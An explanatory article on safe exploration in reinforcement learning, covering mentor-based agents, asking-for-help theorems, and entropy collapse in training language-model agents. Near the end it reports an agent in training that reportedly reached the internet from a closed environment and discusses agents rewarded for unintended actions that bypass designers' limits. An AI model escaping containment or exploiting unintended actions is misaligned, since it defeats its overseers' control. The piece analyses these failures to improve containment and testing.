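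Whoever monitors the agent has to look at recent data separately. In the polished-floor example, the average of the last ten measurements would be close to 0.1 and far outside the old range, long before the overall average showed a problem. Rare failures take longer to find. At Road Runner's final failure rate, a person would have to review about 30,000 random frames to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. At 0.8 seconds per frame, that would take nearly seven hours.

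When a warning sign appears, the engineer should stop exploration before looking for the cause. Before exploration resumes, someone should retest the fallback policy or starting place under the new conditions and discard certificates based on data from before the change. If nobody can identify a safe policy or starting place, none of the certified methods applies, and the agent should explore only in a copy of the environment or under the supervision of someone who can choose actions for it.

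## Asking for help where a mistake cannot be undone

Certified exploration needs a safe starting point. An agent that has none can ask a mentor, a person or trusted policy that chooses an action for it. One reason to ask is that a small risk, repeated often enough, becomes a large one. Suppose a robot can take a short cut along the edge of an open stairwell, and each trip carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall that destroys it. After 100 trips, the chance that it has fallen is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent, and after 500 it is more than 99 per cent.

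### The assumption that every state can be reached again

Much learning theory excludes irreversible mistakes by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

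*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some proofs return the agent to the start after each episode. Others assume that the agent can get back from every state. A less obvious form is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, a robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken is performing optimally, because no policy could earn any reward from there.

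The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what fails without the assumption. An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. An agent that always picks the same action gets no reward if that action is the bad one, and an agent that picks at random loses half the possible reward on average. Exploration doesn't help, because the agent can't undo its first action.

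### Why an agent that must become optimal has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues examine a goal that sounds modest, which is to behave optimally in the end. Their environments include every one whose probabilities a computer could calculate, even if its rules change or its states never repeat. Nothing resets the agent, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the discounted future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

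$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

where $V^*_\nu$ is the best value possible from the same history. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Both definitions judge the agent from its present position, so they already forgive past disasters.

Such agents exist, at least in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but the agent never stops exploring permanently.

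The theorem requires one condition on the true environment, the "No Heaven" assumption. It rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, which would mean receiving nearly the maximum reward forever. The agent can still receive the maximum reward occasionally.

Under this assumption, the theorem holds for any event and any strongly asymptotically optimal agent. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The event that matters here is the agent's destruction. The proof works by contradiction, and the robot at the stairwell can stand for the general case:

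1. Suppose the robot drives along the edge 500 times and never again, although it keeps returning to the stairwell.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the 501st drive brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the robot's guarantee has to cover it.
3. The robot never makes the 501st drive. Its experience is therefore the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
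4. In the second environment, the drive would give the robot a value of 1 each time it returns to the stairwell. Its actual value stays below that by a fixed amount, because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The robot must therefore make the drive infinitely often. Its chance of surviving $n$ drives is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

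Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents, but the dangerous situation must take up a lasting share of the agent's time, not merely recur.

### How far the theorem reaches

An agent can satisfy the theorem without coming to harm if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it had no way to destroy itself. They accept that this description doesn't fit a chess program, and it doesn't fit many ordinary machines either. For example, a gate across a stairwell makes a fall inaccessible to a delivery robot while barely limiting what it can do. The researchers make a similar point about parents, who arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

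The theorem also gives no timescale. Suppose the robot drives along the edge with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, so its risk at that step is $0.01/t$. These risks add up to infinity, so the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually, but the probability that this has happened reaches one half only after about $10^{30}$ steps.

Agents with weaker aims can stop exploring. One that has to do well only in a limited family of environments may be able to rule out a miraculous 501st drive. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, may also stop because exploring no longer seems worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50 per cent belief that it will always give 0. With a discount of 0.9, trying the second action at the first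 step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails, the belief that the action will always give 0 rises to 99 per cent. The expected value of any further try is then at most 0.455, so the agent gives up and will not find out if the action starts giving 1 at step 1,000.

Giving up the guarantee does not make an agent safe. The ε-greedy robot has no such guarantee in general environments and still goes down the stairs. The theorem is strong evidence against demanding optimality in every possible environment, but it doesn't rule out careful exploration by an agent that knows something about its surroundings. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post by one of the researchers, argues that exploration isn't safe, so a person or another trusted entity should do it for the agent. That goes further than the theorem, but it is sensible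 advice when a designer doesn't know which mistakes are recoverable.

### Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It begins with a probability for every environment and every mentor policy it considers possible, and it updates these from experience. Most of the time, it takes whatever action has the highest expected value under its beliefs. At each step, it defers to the mentor with probability

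$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}w_m\sum_{k<m}\min\left(\frac{\eta\,G_{m,k}}{m},\,1\right),\qquad w_m=\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is how much Mentee expects its beliefs to change over $m$ steps of mentor control that started $k$ steps ago, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The sum leaves out stretches that would have started before the first step. One-step stretches contribute at most 1/2 to the total and two-step stretches at most 1/6. Longer stretches matter because some things take several moves to learn, as with the robot's five-move detour through the upper row.

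Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably goes to zero, and in the long run its value is provably at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same history. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, whereas continuing to defer with some fixed probability would require it to keep learning forever. The second holds because its predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's, and it would switch if the mentor's policy were clearly better. Unlike an agent that only imitates, Mentee can also outperform the mentor.

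The proofs assume that Mentee's initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee does not become more and more farsighted. Mentee's exploration is safe only if the mentor is safe. Even with a safe mentor, Mentee can enter a trap when it is not exploring, because it wrongly believes that the trap yields high reward. The second result would then hold trivially, since the mentor could do no better from inside the trap.

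In the experiment, agents moved around a 10 by 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and a trapped agent received −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, explored until they fell into traps. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than those three agents and more than its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of its steps.

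This is encouraging because such a poor mentor was enough. But the agents knew from the start that every cell was empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A real machine would have no such list. The full version of Mentee would have to weigh every computable environment, which is impractical.

Cohen and colleagues prefer human blocking, as in the Atari experiments, when a person can recognize a dangerous action as it arises. They think a mentor is more useful in complex environments, where people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because they would never think of it, and may not recognize it when an agent attempts it.

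### Asking too rarely can be fatal

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without Bayesian beliefs and ask how many questions an agent needs. At each step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$, then either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs, and its regret is

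$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^T\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^T\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The product is much stricter than an average. A payoff of 0.999 at every step looks excellent, but over 1,000 steps it leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened.

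To use an answer more than once, the agent needs some link between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Advice given at $x'$ is therefore almost as good as fresh advice at $x$ if $x$ and $x'$ are close. If $L$ is 0.1 per metre, advice from 20 centimetres away adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

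Even so, they prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their construction divides a line of length 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle. The agent cannot infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another.

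Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 questions, about 31,600 sections and an $L$ of 1. The questions cover at most 3 per cent of the sections. Elsewhere the agent has to guess, so it makes about 484,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of one in 126,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. For catastrophe to be nearly certain, the number of sections must therefore be between the number of questions and the number of steps. Such a number always exists if the rate of asking goes to zero.

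This worst-case result means that no rule for asking can be safe everywhere without further knowledge of the mentor. It doesn't predict that every agent that seldom asks will fail, because few real tasks have a safe action that flips at random between thousands of neighbouring strips.

### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The extra knowledge can be a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Suppose the mentor always turns back when the stairs are closer than some fixed distance. Its answer at 1 metre then restricts its possible answers at 2 metres, whereas the answers in the construction with sections were independent. The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension are two standard measures of how freely a class of policies can combine answers. Plaut and colleagues require one of them to be finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, they also require that the inputs not concentrate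 too heavily on particular points.

To limit the number of mistakes, their algorithm asks for help at random with a small probability and reduces the weight of every candidate policy that predicted the wrong answer. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also looks for an earlier question on which the mentor chose the action it now proposes, and asks for help if the nearest such question is too far away. With $L$ = 0.1 per metre and a threshold of 1 centimetre, a mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so 20 mistakes add at most 2 percentage points. A threshold of 10 centimetres would allow ten times as much added risk.

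With suitable settings, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. An agent with a longer run ahead asks more questions in total and uses a stricter threshold, so its total risk is smaller. This result compares runs of different planned lengths, so it does not imply that a single run gets steadily safer.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

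The 2024 model measures only whether the agent avoids catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards in a Markov decision process with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. It also replaces the lenient comparison with one in which the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the whole difference counts against the agent.

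Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total loss in this setting is at most $T+1$ times its loss in the catastrophe problem, where $T$ is the number of steps. The reason, roughly, is that a mistake can lose the agent at most all the remaining reward. If the loss in the catastrophe problem is 0.01 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 10,000 units of reward, or 0.01 per step. The loss in the catastrophe problem goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the agent's average loss of reward per step does too. They describe this as possibly the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where errors may be irreparable.

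Local generalization now has to hold for transitions too, so that the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states. In the paper's example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a distance measure based on size alone breaks the assumption, and the agent needs one that treats the two spots as different. The agent must compute the distance to the nearest relevant question exactly, but it doesn't have to know $L$ or how the states are represented.

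The main practical obstacle is the number of questions. In a state space with $n$ dimensions, the bound on the rate of asking shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten. Over a million steps, the published settings give about 31,600 random questions in one dimension and about 534,000 in ten, which is more than half of all steps. These counts exclude questions about unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that earlier data could replace many of the questions. The theorem is best read as support for a general design in which an agent follows an ordinary learned policy and asks for help in unfamiliar states.

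### Where a mentor does not help

An agent can ask for help in time only if it notices that something is unfamiliar. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a test in the video game CoinRun. The agent had trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end. In the test, the coin was elsewhere, and the agent ran past it to the wall. When the agent asked for help, a mentor took over for the rest of the level. Using several established detectors of unfamiliar inputs, including an ensemble, to decide when to ask worked no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

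The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. In the other, it had a fixed probability of asking at each step. If that probability is 1 per cent, the agent gets help in 39 per cent of levels that last 50 steps and in 99 per cent of those that last 500, so the second method mostly helps agents that are stuck. That is useful in CoinRun, where running to the wrong place does no harm, but it would be useless at the stairwell, where the agent would fall before it had been delayed long enough to get help.

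The agent also cannot rely on the mentor to know the useful action. If the mentor has only ever driven the grid robot along the lower row, it may not know the way round the crate when the robot asks for help. An expert can reveal an action the agent was unaware of, as in the coffee-robot experiment, but only if the expert knows that action. In the 2025 algorithm, the agent receives no feedback except the mentor's answers, so it cannot learn that the mentor is wrong. According to Plaut and colleagues, an earlier algorithm by Kosoy can do better than its mentor in the long run if the mentor acts safely and sometimes takes the best action, but it requires a finite number of states and of possible environments.

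A change in the environment can also make old advice wrong. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, and their algorithms keep every answer. If the robot's sensors can't detect the crate, the starting cell still looks familiar and the algorithm still applies the old advice to go right. In the 2025 algorithm, each wrong prediction divides a candidate policy's weight by $e$. If the outdated policy has correctly predicted 500 answers that its rival got wrong, the two reach equal weight only after 500 contrary answers. If the algorithm asks at random on 3 per cent of steps, collecting those answers takes about 16,000 visits to the affected states. As published, the algorithm also takes its own action when it asks at random, even if the mentor has just recommended another, and an engineer should change this.

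If it survives a surprise, Mentee should in principle adapt better, since it allows for environments with changing rules and the surprise can increase how much it expects to learn.

When there is no mentor, the agent can abstain by handing over to a safe fallback policy. Plaut describes an algorithm that acts in states close to its training conditions, gradually learns where its policy works, and abstains in very unfamiliar states. Its guarantee assumes that rewards change smoothly between similar states and that each state is drawn independently from one distribution, so it does not cover a sudden change in the environment. Plaut also reports a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The test did not compare these instructions with a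 general instruction to be careful, so the option of quitting may not explain the whole gain in safety.

### Setting and checking a rule for asking

A designer can start from the acceptable total risk. If an agent will make 10,000 decisions without help and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible error, the average risk per decision must be at most about one in a million. Testing alone can hardly establish this, because it would take about 3 million decisions without such an error to reach 95 per cent confidence. The agent should therefore always ask before taking an action the designer already knows is irreversible, however confident the agent is.

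For everything else, the designer needs a signal of unfamiliarity and a threshold, which can be chosen and checked on separate groups of changed environments, as with exploration settings. It also helps to compare the agent with one that asks equally often but at random, since some detectors in CoinRun did no better than random asking. The probabilities the agent assigns need the same check. Plaut reports that in language models tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer helped to predict whether it was right, but answers with a probability of 90 per cent were not right at that rate.

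A signal that catches 90 per cent of dangerous decisions can still fall far short of what is needed. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerous, the agent in the example above faces about ten dangerous decisions, and the signal misses about one. The agent would have to get that one right 99 per cent of the time to stay within the limit. The designer should count missed cases directly, along with near misses, which reveal a danger without causing damage.

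After deployment, the agent should keep asking some questions in familiar situations and follow the answers. If it asks about 1 per cent of its decisions at random, and a change has made the earlier advice wrong for 5 per cent of them, an answer will contradict that advice about once in 2,000 decisions. The agent can never stop asking entirely, because the mentor's advice may go out of date. When contradictions appear, someone should discard the answers from before the change, as with old safety certificates.

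The mentor needs testing too, under the same changes as the agent. Mentors should be able to answer that they don't know, and the agent should then use its fallback. The fallback also has to cover the time before an answer arrives. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in the five seconds a person takes to respond, so it must slow down or stop safely on its own. If neither the mentor nor the fallback can handle a likely change, the agent should not operate where that change could cause irreversible harm.

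## Exploration in the training of language-model agents

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, a program usually checks the finished answers, so nobody has to choose actions for the model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the text so far is the state, and the whole answer is an episode.

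### Sampling as exploration

The model explores because it draws each token at random from its own probabilities, so it can answer the same question in different ways. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares these answers with each other. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, describe its main steps:

1. Draw a group of $G$ answers to one question.
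2. Give each answer a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, $\hat A_i=(R_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, over the group.
4. Make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If only one answer in a group of 16 is right, it has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has −0.26. If 15 are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, leaves such groups out of training.

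Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of using an unusual strategy each time it answers a question. The chance that at least one answer in a group of 16 uses it is $1-0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6 per cent. In the other 98.4 per cent of groups, the strategy gets no reinforcement, however good it is. It would take 188 groups on that question to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the strategy at least once, but a run that goes through its questions once draws only one group for each.

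A strategy that suits many questions is much more likely to appear. In a training set of 17,000 questions, it would appear in about 270 groups, and training could then reinforce it. If its probability is one in a million, it has only a 24 per cent chance of appearing at all. Updates from other answers may still change that probability, because the same network produces every answer, but the strategy's own success can't reinforce it until the model has tried it.

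Training may barely reinforce a good but unusual strategy even when the model tries it. If the usual strategy also solves the question, most answers in the group are correct and the unusual one gets an advantage close to zero. Training therefore does little to preserve a second way of solving a problem, which the model would need if the first stopped working. Similarly, the grid robot gained little from keeping a second route before the crate blocked its usual one.

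### Policy entropy and its collapse

Developers usually monitor exploration through policy entropy, which is the entropy $H$ from maximum-entropy training, calculated for each token choice and averaged over all tokens in the sampled answers. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.25 if the probabilities are 93 and 7 per cent, and to 0.06 if they are 99 and 1 per cent.

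In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and then fell to nearly zero. If each step used one batch of 32 problems, the model had seen less than a tenth of the problems when most of its exploration ended.

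*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop that reduces exploration. Reinforcing successful answers concentrates probability on them, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes. Training then reinforces an even narrower range of answers.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.33. An update that raises the likelier token to 92 per cent lowers the entropy to 0.28, while one that raises the rarer token to 12 per cent increases it to 0.37. But the model samples the likelier token nine times as often, so when both lead to right answers, entropy falls on balance. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse.

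Several features of training can speed up the decline in exploration. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20 per cent within a batch. This limit, called clipping, holds back rare tokens most, because a token at 60 per cent can rise to 72 per cent but one at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent. Under the standard settings, making several updates from the same batch also speeds up the decline. Jin and colleagues found that extra updates raised the reward in training but improved average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than 1 per cent.

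Entropy collapse does not seem to require clipping or repeated updates. When Xu and colleagues made only one update per batch, so that clipping had no effect, entropy fell in almost the same way. They also used a higher learning rate for those runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repeated updates.

Jin and colleagues found that less varied training problems also led to lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000. Entropy may already be low when reinforcement learning begins because of earlier supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that this starting entropy fell from 0.227 after one pass through the examples to 0.120 after 5.8 passes. A model that then gets few answers right can stop learning. At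 a success rate of 1 per cent, for example, 85 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain no right answer.

### Ways to keep a model exploring

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, as in maximum-entropy training. Its coefficient is hard to set, because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply. An adaptive version applies the bonus only when entropy is below a chosen level, and keeps strengthening it until entropy returns to that level. When Jin and colleagues used this to hold entropy near its starting value, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, kept improving and overtook that of a model without the bonus, which shows that performance can improve without a loss of entropy.

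Clip-Higher, a part of DAPO, lets a token's probability grow by 28 per cent per batch instead of 20. This prevents entropy collapse but can push entropy too high. In a run by Wu and colleagues, entropy surged between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100. The model kept varying its answers, but its accuracy stopped improving.

Their own remedy replaces the group's mean with a quantile as the baseline in the advantage formula. With the quantile set to 0.4, if at most 60 per cent of a group's answers are right, the algorithm reinforces the right answers and ignores the wrong ones. If more than 60 per cent are right, it discourages the wrong answers and ignores the right ones. The second rule stops the model from concentrating further on strategies that already work. The change raised accuracy on single answers and left the chance of at least one success in 16 tries about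 the same.

Xu and colleagues instead estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the updates so that the total increase matches the total decrease. For example, if some updates would lower entropy by a total of 9 units and the rest would raise it by 3, the method multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both come to 4.5. This aims to keep entropy constant, which is not always desirable, because a model should become more certain about some things as it learns.

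*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that use tools, treats a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if reward has also stopped rising. When both happen, developers return to the last version saved before the collapse and restart training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Only raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, helps less. According to *STARE* (2026), it delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

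### Does lower entropy make a model less robust?

The clearest evidence of harm from entropy collapse concerns a model's confidence. Jin and colleagues trained models with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative coefficient deliberately encouraged collapse. Models trained with lower coefficients gave higher probabilities to both their right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two was smaller. An agent that asks for help when its most probable action has a low probability would therefore seldom ask after a collapse, even when it was wrong.

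A model may also lose alternative solutions. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and five related methods. On the MATH500 test, they measured accuracy when the model gave its most probable answer and the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers was right. On a separate set of problems, they grouped correct solutions by strategy and measured how much of the original variety remained. For most versions of the larger model, the results were:

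| Version | Most probable answer right | At least one of 64 right | Variety of strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Training roughly doubled accuracy on the most probable answer, while the chance of at least one success in 64 tries stayed the same or fell. Methods that retained more variety tended to do better over 64 tries. These results are consistent with training mostly making the model use its best strategies more often, so that it sometimes stops using others. But each method had only one run per model size, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

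Other results suggest that low entropy is often harmless. A quarter of the way through training, GTPO had driven entropy close to zero, but accuracy was still far above that of the untrained model. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on other skills. As entropy fell, average coding scores tended to rise (a correlation of −0.89) and instruction-following scores tended to fall (+0.63). These correlations are weak evidence of cause, because many other things change during training, but they show that entropy alone doesn't predict how well a model does outside its training tasks.

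Yu and colleagues explain the mixed results by arguing that total entropy can't tell lost errors from lost solution strategies. If $Y$ is the whole answer, $R$ its reward and $p$ the chance of a right answer, then

$$H(Y)=H(R)+p\,H(Y|R{=}1)+(1-p)\,H(Y|R{=}0).$$

The terms measure uncertainty about success, variety among right answers and variety among wrong ones.

Suppose a model is right half the time, using two strategies equally often, and spreads its errors evenly over eight wrong answers. Its total entropy is 2.08. One kind of training makes the model always right while it still uses both strategies equally, which lowers its entropy to 0.69. Another kind leaves it using only one strategy, right 86 per cent of the time and still making all eight errors, with an entropy of 0.70. The two trained models have almost the same total entropy, but only the first has another strategy to use if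 one fails.

The researchers measure the remaining diversity as the effective number of strategies, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the strategies among valid correct solutions. Trained models of both sizes kept between 83.7 and 99.9 per cent of this number. The lowest figure is a modest loss, equivalent to two equally common strategies shifting to a split of about 79 to 21. Because these figures are averages, a strategy could still have almost disappeared on some questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that such losses might reduce robustness in unfamiliar conditions, among other things, but they did not test this.

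Wrong answers had higher average token entropy than right ones in all 12 final models that the researchers compared, so some of the entropy that training removes is probably just error. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), a study of agents that type commands into a terminal, similarly found that the method with the highest final entropy was not the best over 16 attempts. Agents that had learned from the terminal's responses as well as from example commands did better. Raising the other agents' temperature until their entropy matched did not account for this advantage.

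Some newer methods are designed to preserve only useful entropy. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) maintains entropy in successful answers and reduces it in failed ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) adds a bonus for "effective entropy", which counts only variety among answers that pass the check. This is a better target than total entropy, but the check reflects conditions during training, so neither method protects a strategy that fails now but would work after conditions change.

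How much a lost strategy matters also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion* found that collapse mainly reduced how often a model produced correct solutions, rather than which problems it could solve at all. A strategy with a probability of 0.001 is still available to someone who samples thousands of answers and checks them, but an agent that gets one attempt at a real task will almost never use it.

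An engineer can test for this by choosing tasks with at least two known solutions and blocking the one the model uses most often. If the model succeeds less often on these modified tasks after reinforcement learning than before, training has probably made it less robust, regardless of its entropy. The same test works for agents when tools fail or disappear.

A model can also lose a working strategy abruptly. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the larger model's accuracy with a method called Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so it hardly ever reached a final answer. By then almost every group of answers was entirely wrong, and the model had almost no successes to learn from.

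### Actions that the designers did not know about

An agent with tools can also explore too much. Its designers may list ten tools, but if one of them runs commands on a computer, the agent's action set includes everything those commands can do. Here the designers are the ones unaware of an action, and the agent may discover it during training before they do.

Suppose a language-model agent makes 16 attempts at each of 17,000 tasks, with 100 actions per attempt. That is about 27 million actions, so an action with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly occur at least once. If that action completes a task in a way the designers did not intend, and the other 15 attempts fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, the same advantage it would give a legitimate solution. A shield or cost limit helps only if it covers that action or the resulting harm.

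Longer tasks give an agent more chances to find such actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a persistent model in limited internal use failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

The Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and that OpenAI paused some of its training. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had said earlier that it would not resume training the model involved.

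One interpretation of this event is that it was an exploration failure, in which training encouraged the agent to try whatever might help with its task, and the agent had more actions available than its designers believed. There are at least two competing interpretations.

The first problem is weak containment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". A closed environment should contain the agent whatever it tries. The response was also slow. According to the Hindustan Times, a person acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run failed to stop automatically as expected, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it.

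The second is poor alignment, meaning that a well-behaved agent would have left the opening alone even if it had found it. Writing about an earlier incident, in July 2026, OpenAI said that prevention would require work on both alignment and security. All three readings may be partly right, and they call for different checks:

- If containment was the only fault, closing the gap is enough.
- If training reinforced the search for openings, the agent will probably find others, so developers should check whether unauthorized actions earned reward.
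- If the agent disregarded a limit it understood, developers should test whether it respects that limit in a sealed copy where an opening appears to exist.

### Accidents in training and an agent's own choices

Exploration happens at two levels in these systems. The training algorithm explores across episodes when it samples 16 attempts and compares them. The agent can also explore within an episode, for example by opening a folder to see what it contains before deciding what to do. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah discussed what this distinction means for the term "safe exploration".

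Hubinger's post *Exploring safe exploration* responds to Shah's remark that machine learning currently defines the term as the agent not making "an accidental mistake". Hubinger objected that it is unclear whose view determines what counts as an accident:

- For an engineer, any unintended failure is an accident, which covers most of AI safety.
- For the agent, an accident is a failure it did not intend. This makes sense only if the agent has goals, and avoiding such failures is simply a matter of being capable.
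- Judged by the training objective, any mistake with a low reward is an accident, including every failure to generalize.

He proposed defining safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes, and saw current research as reducing the reward lost during that exploration. He also wanted researchers to ask whether exploration helps an agent pursue its present goal or helps correct that goal. In the comments on the post, he argued that an agent with its own goal will explore only as far as this serves that goal. For instance, a robot that has learned to seek the right-hand end of a row might look for better routes there, but would have no reason to find out whether it should have been seeking the charger instead.

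Shah replied that he had been reporting how the field uses the term, and that AI safety researchers should not give it a conflicting meaning. He agreed that the definition doesn't make sense for powerful systems, because it takes the view of an engineer who stands outside the whole system. He thought it made a lot of sense for current systems. An engineer may want to train a self-driving car without a single collision, and can use what they know about driving to guide the training, as with human blocking and shields.

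Shah then asked for a situation in which improving exploration across episodes would differ from preventing accidental mistakes. Hubinger could not give one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear enough meaning. This is a weakness in his proposal, since an engineer can count collisions more easily than measure "better exploration". Shah's definition is more useful for testing a car or a robot in training.

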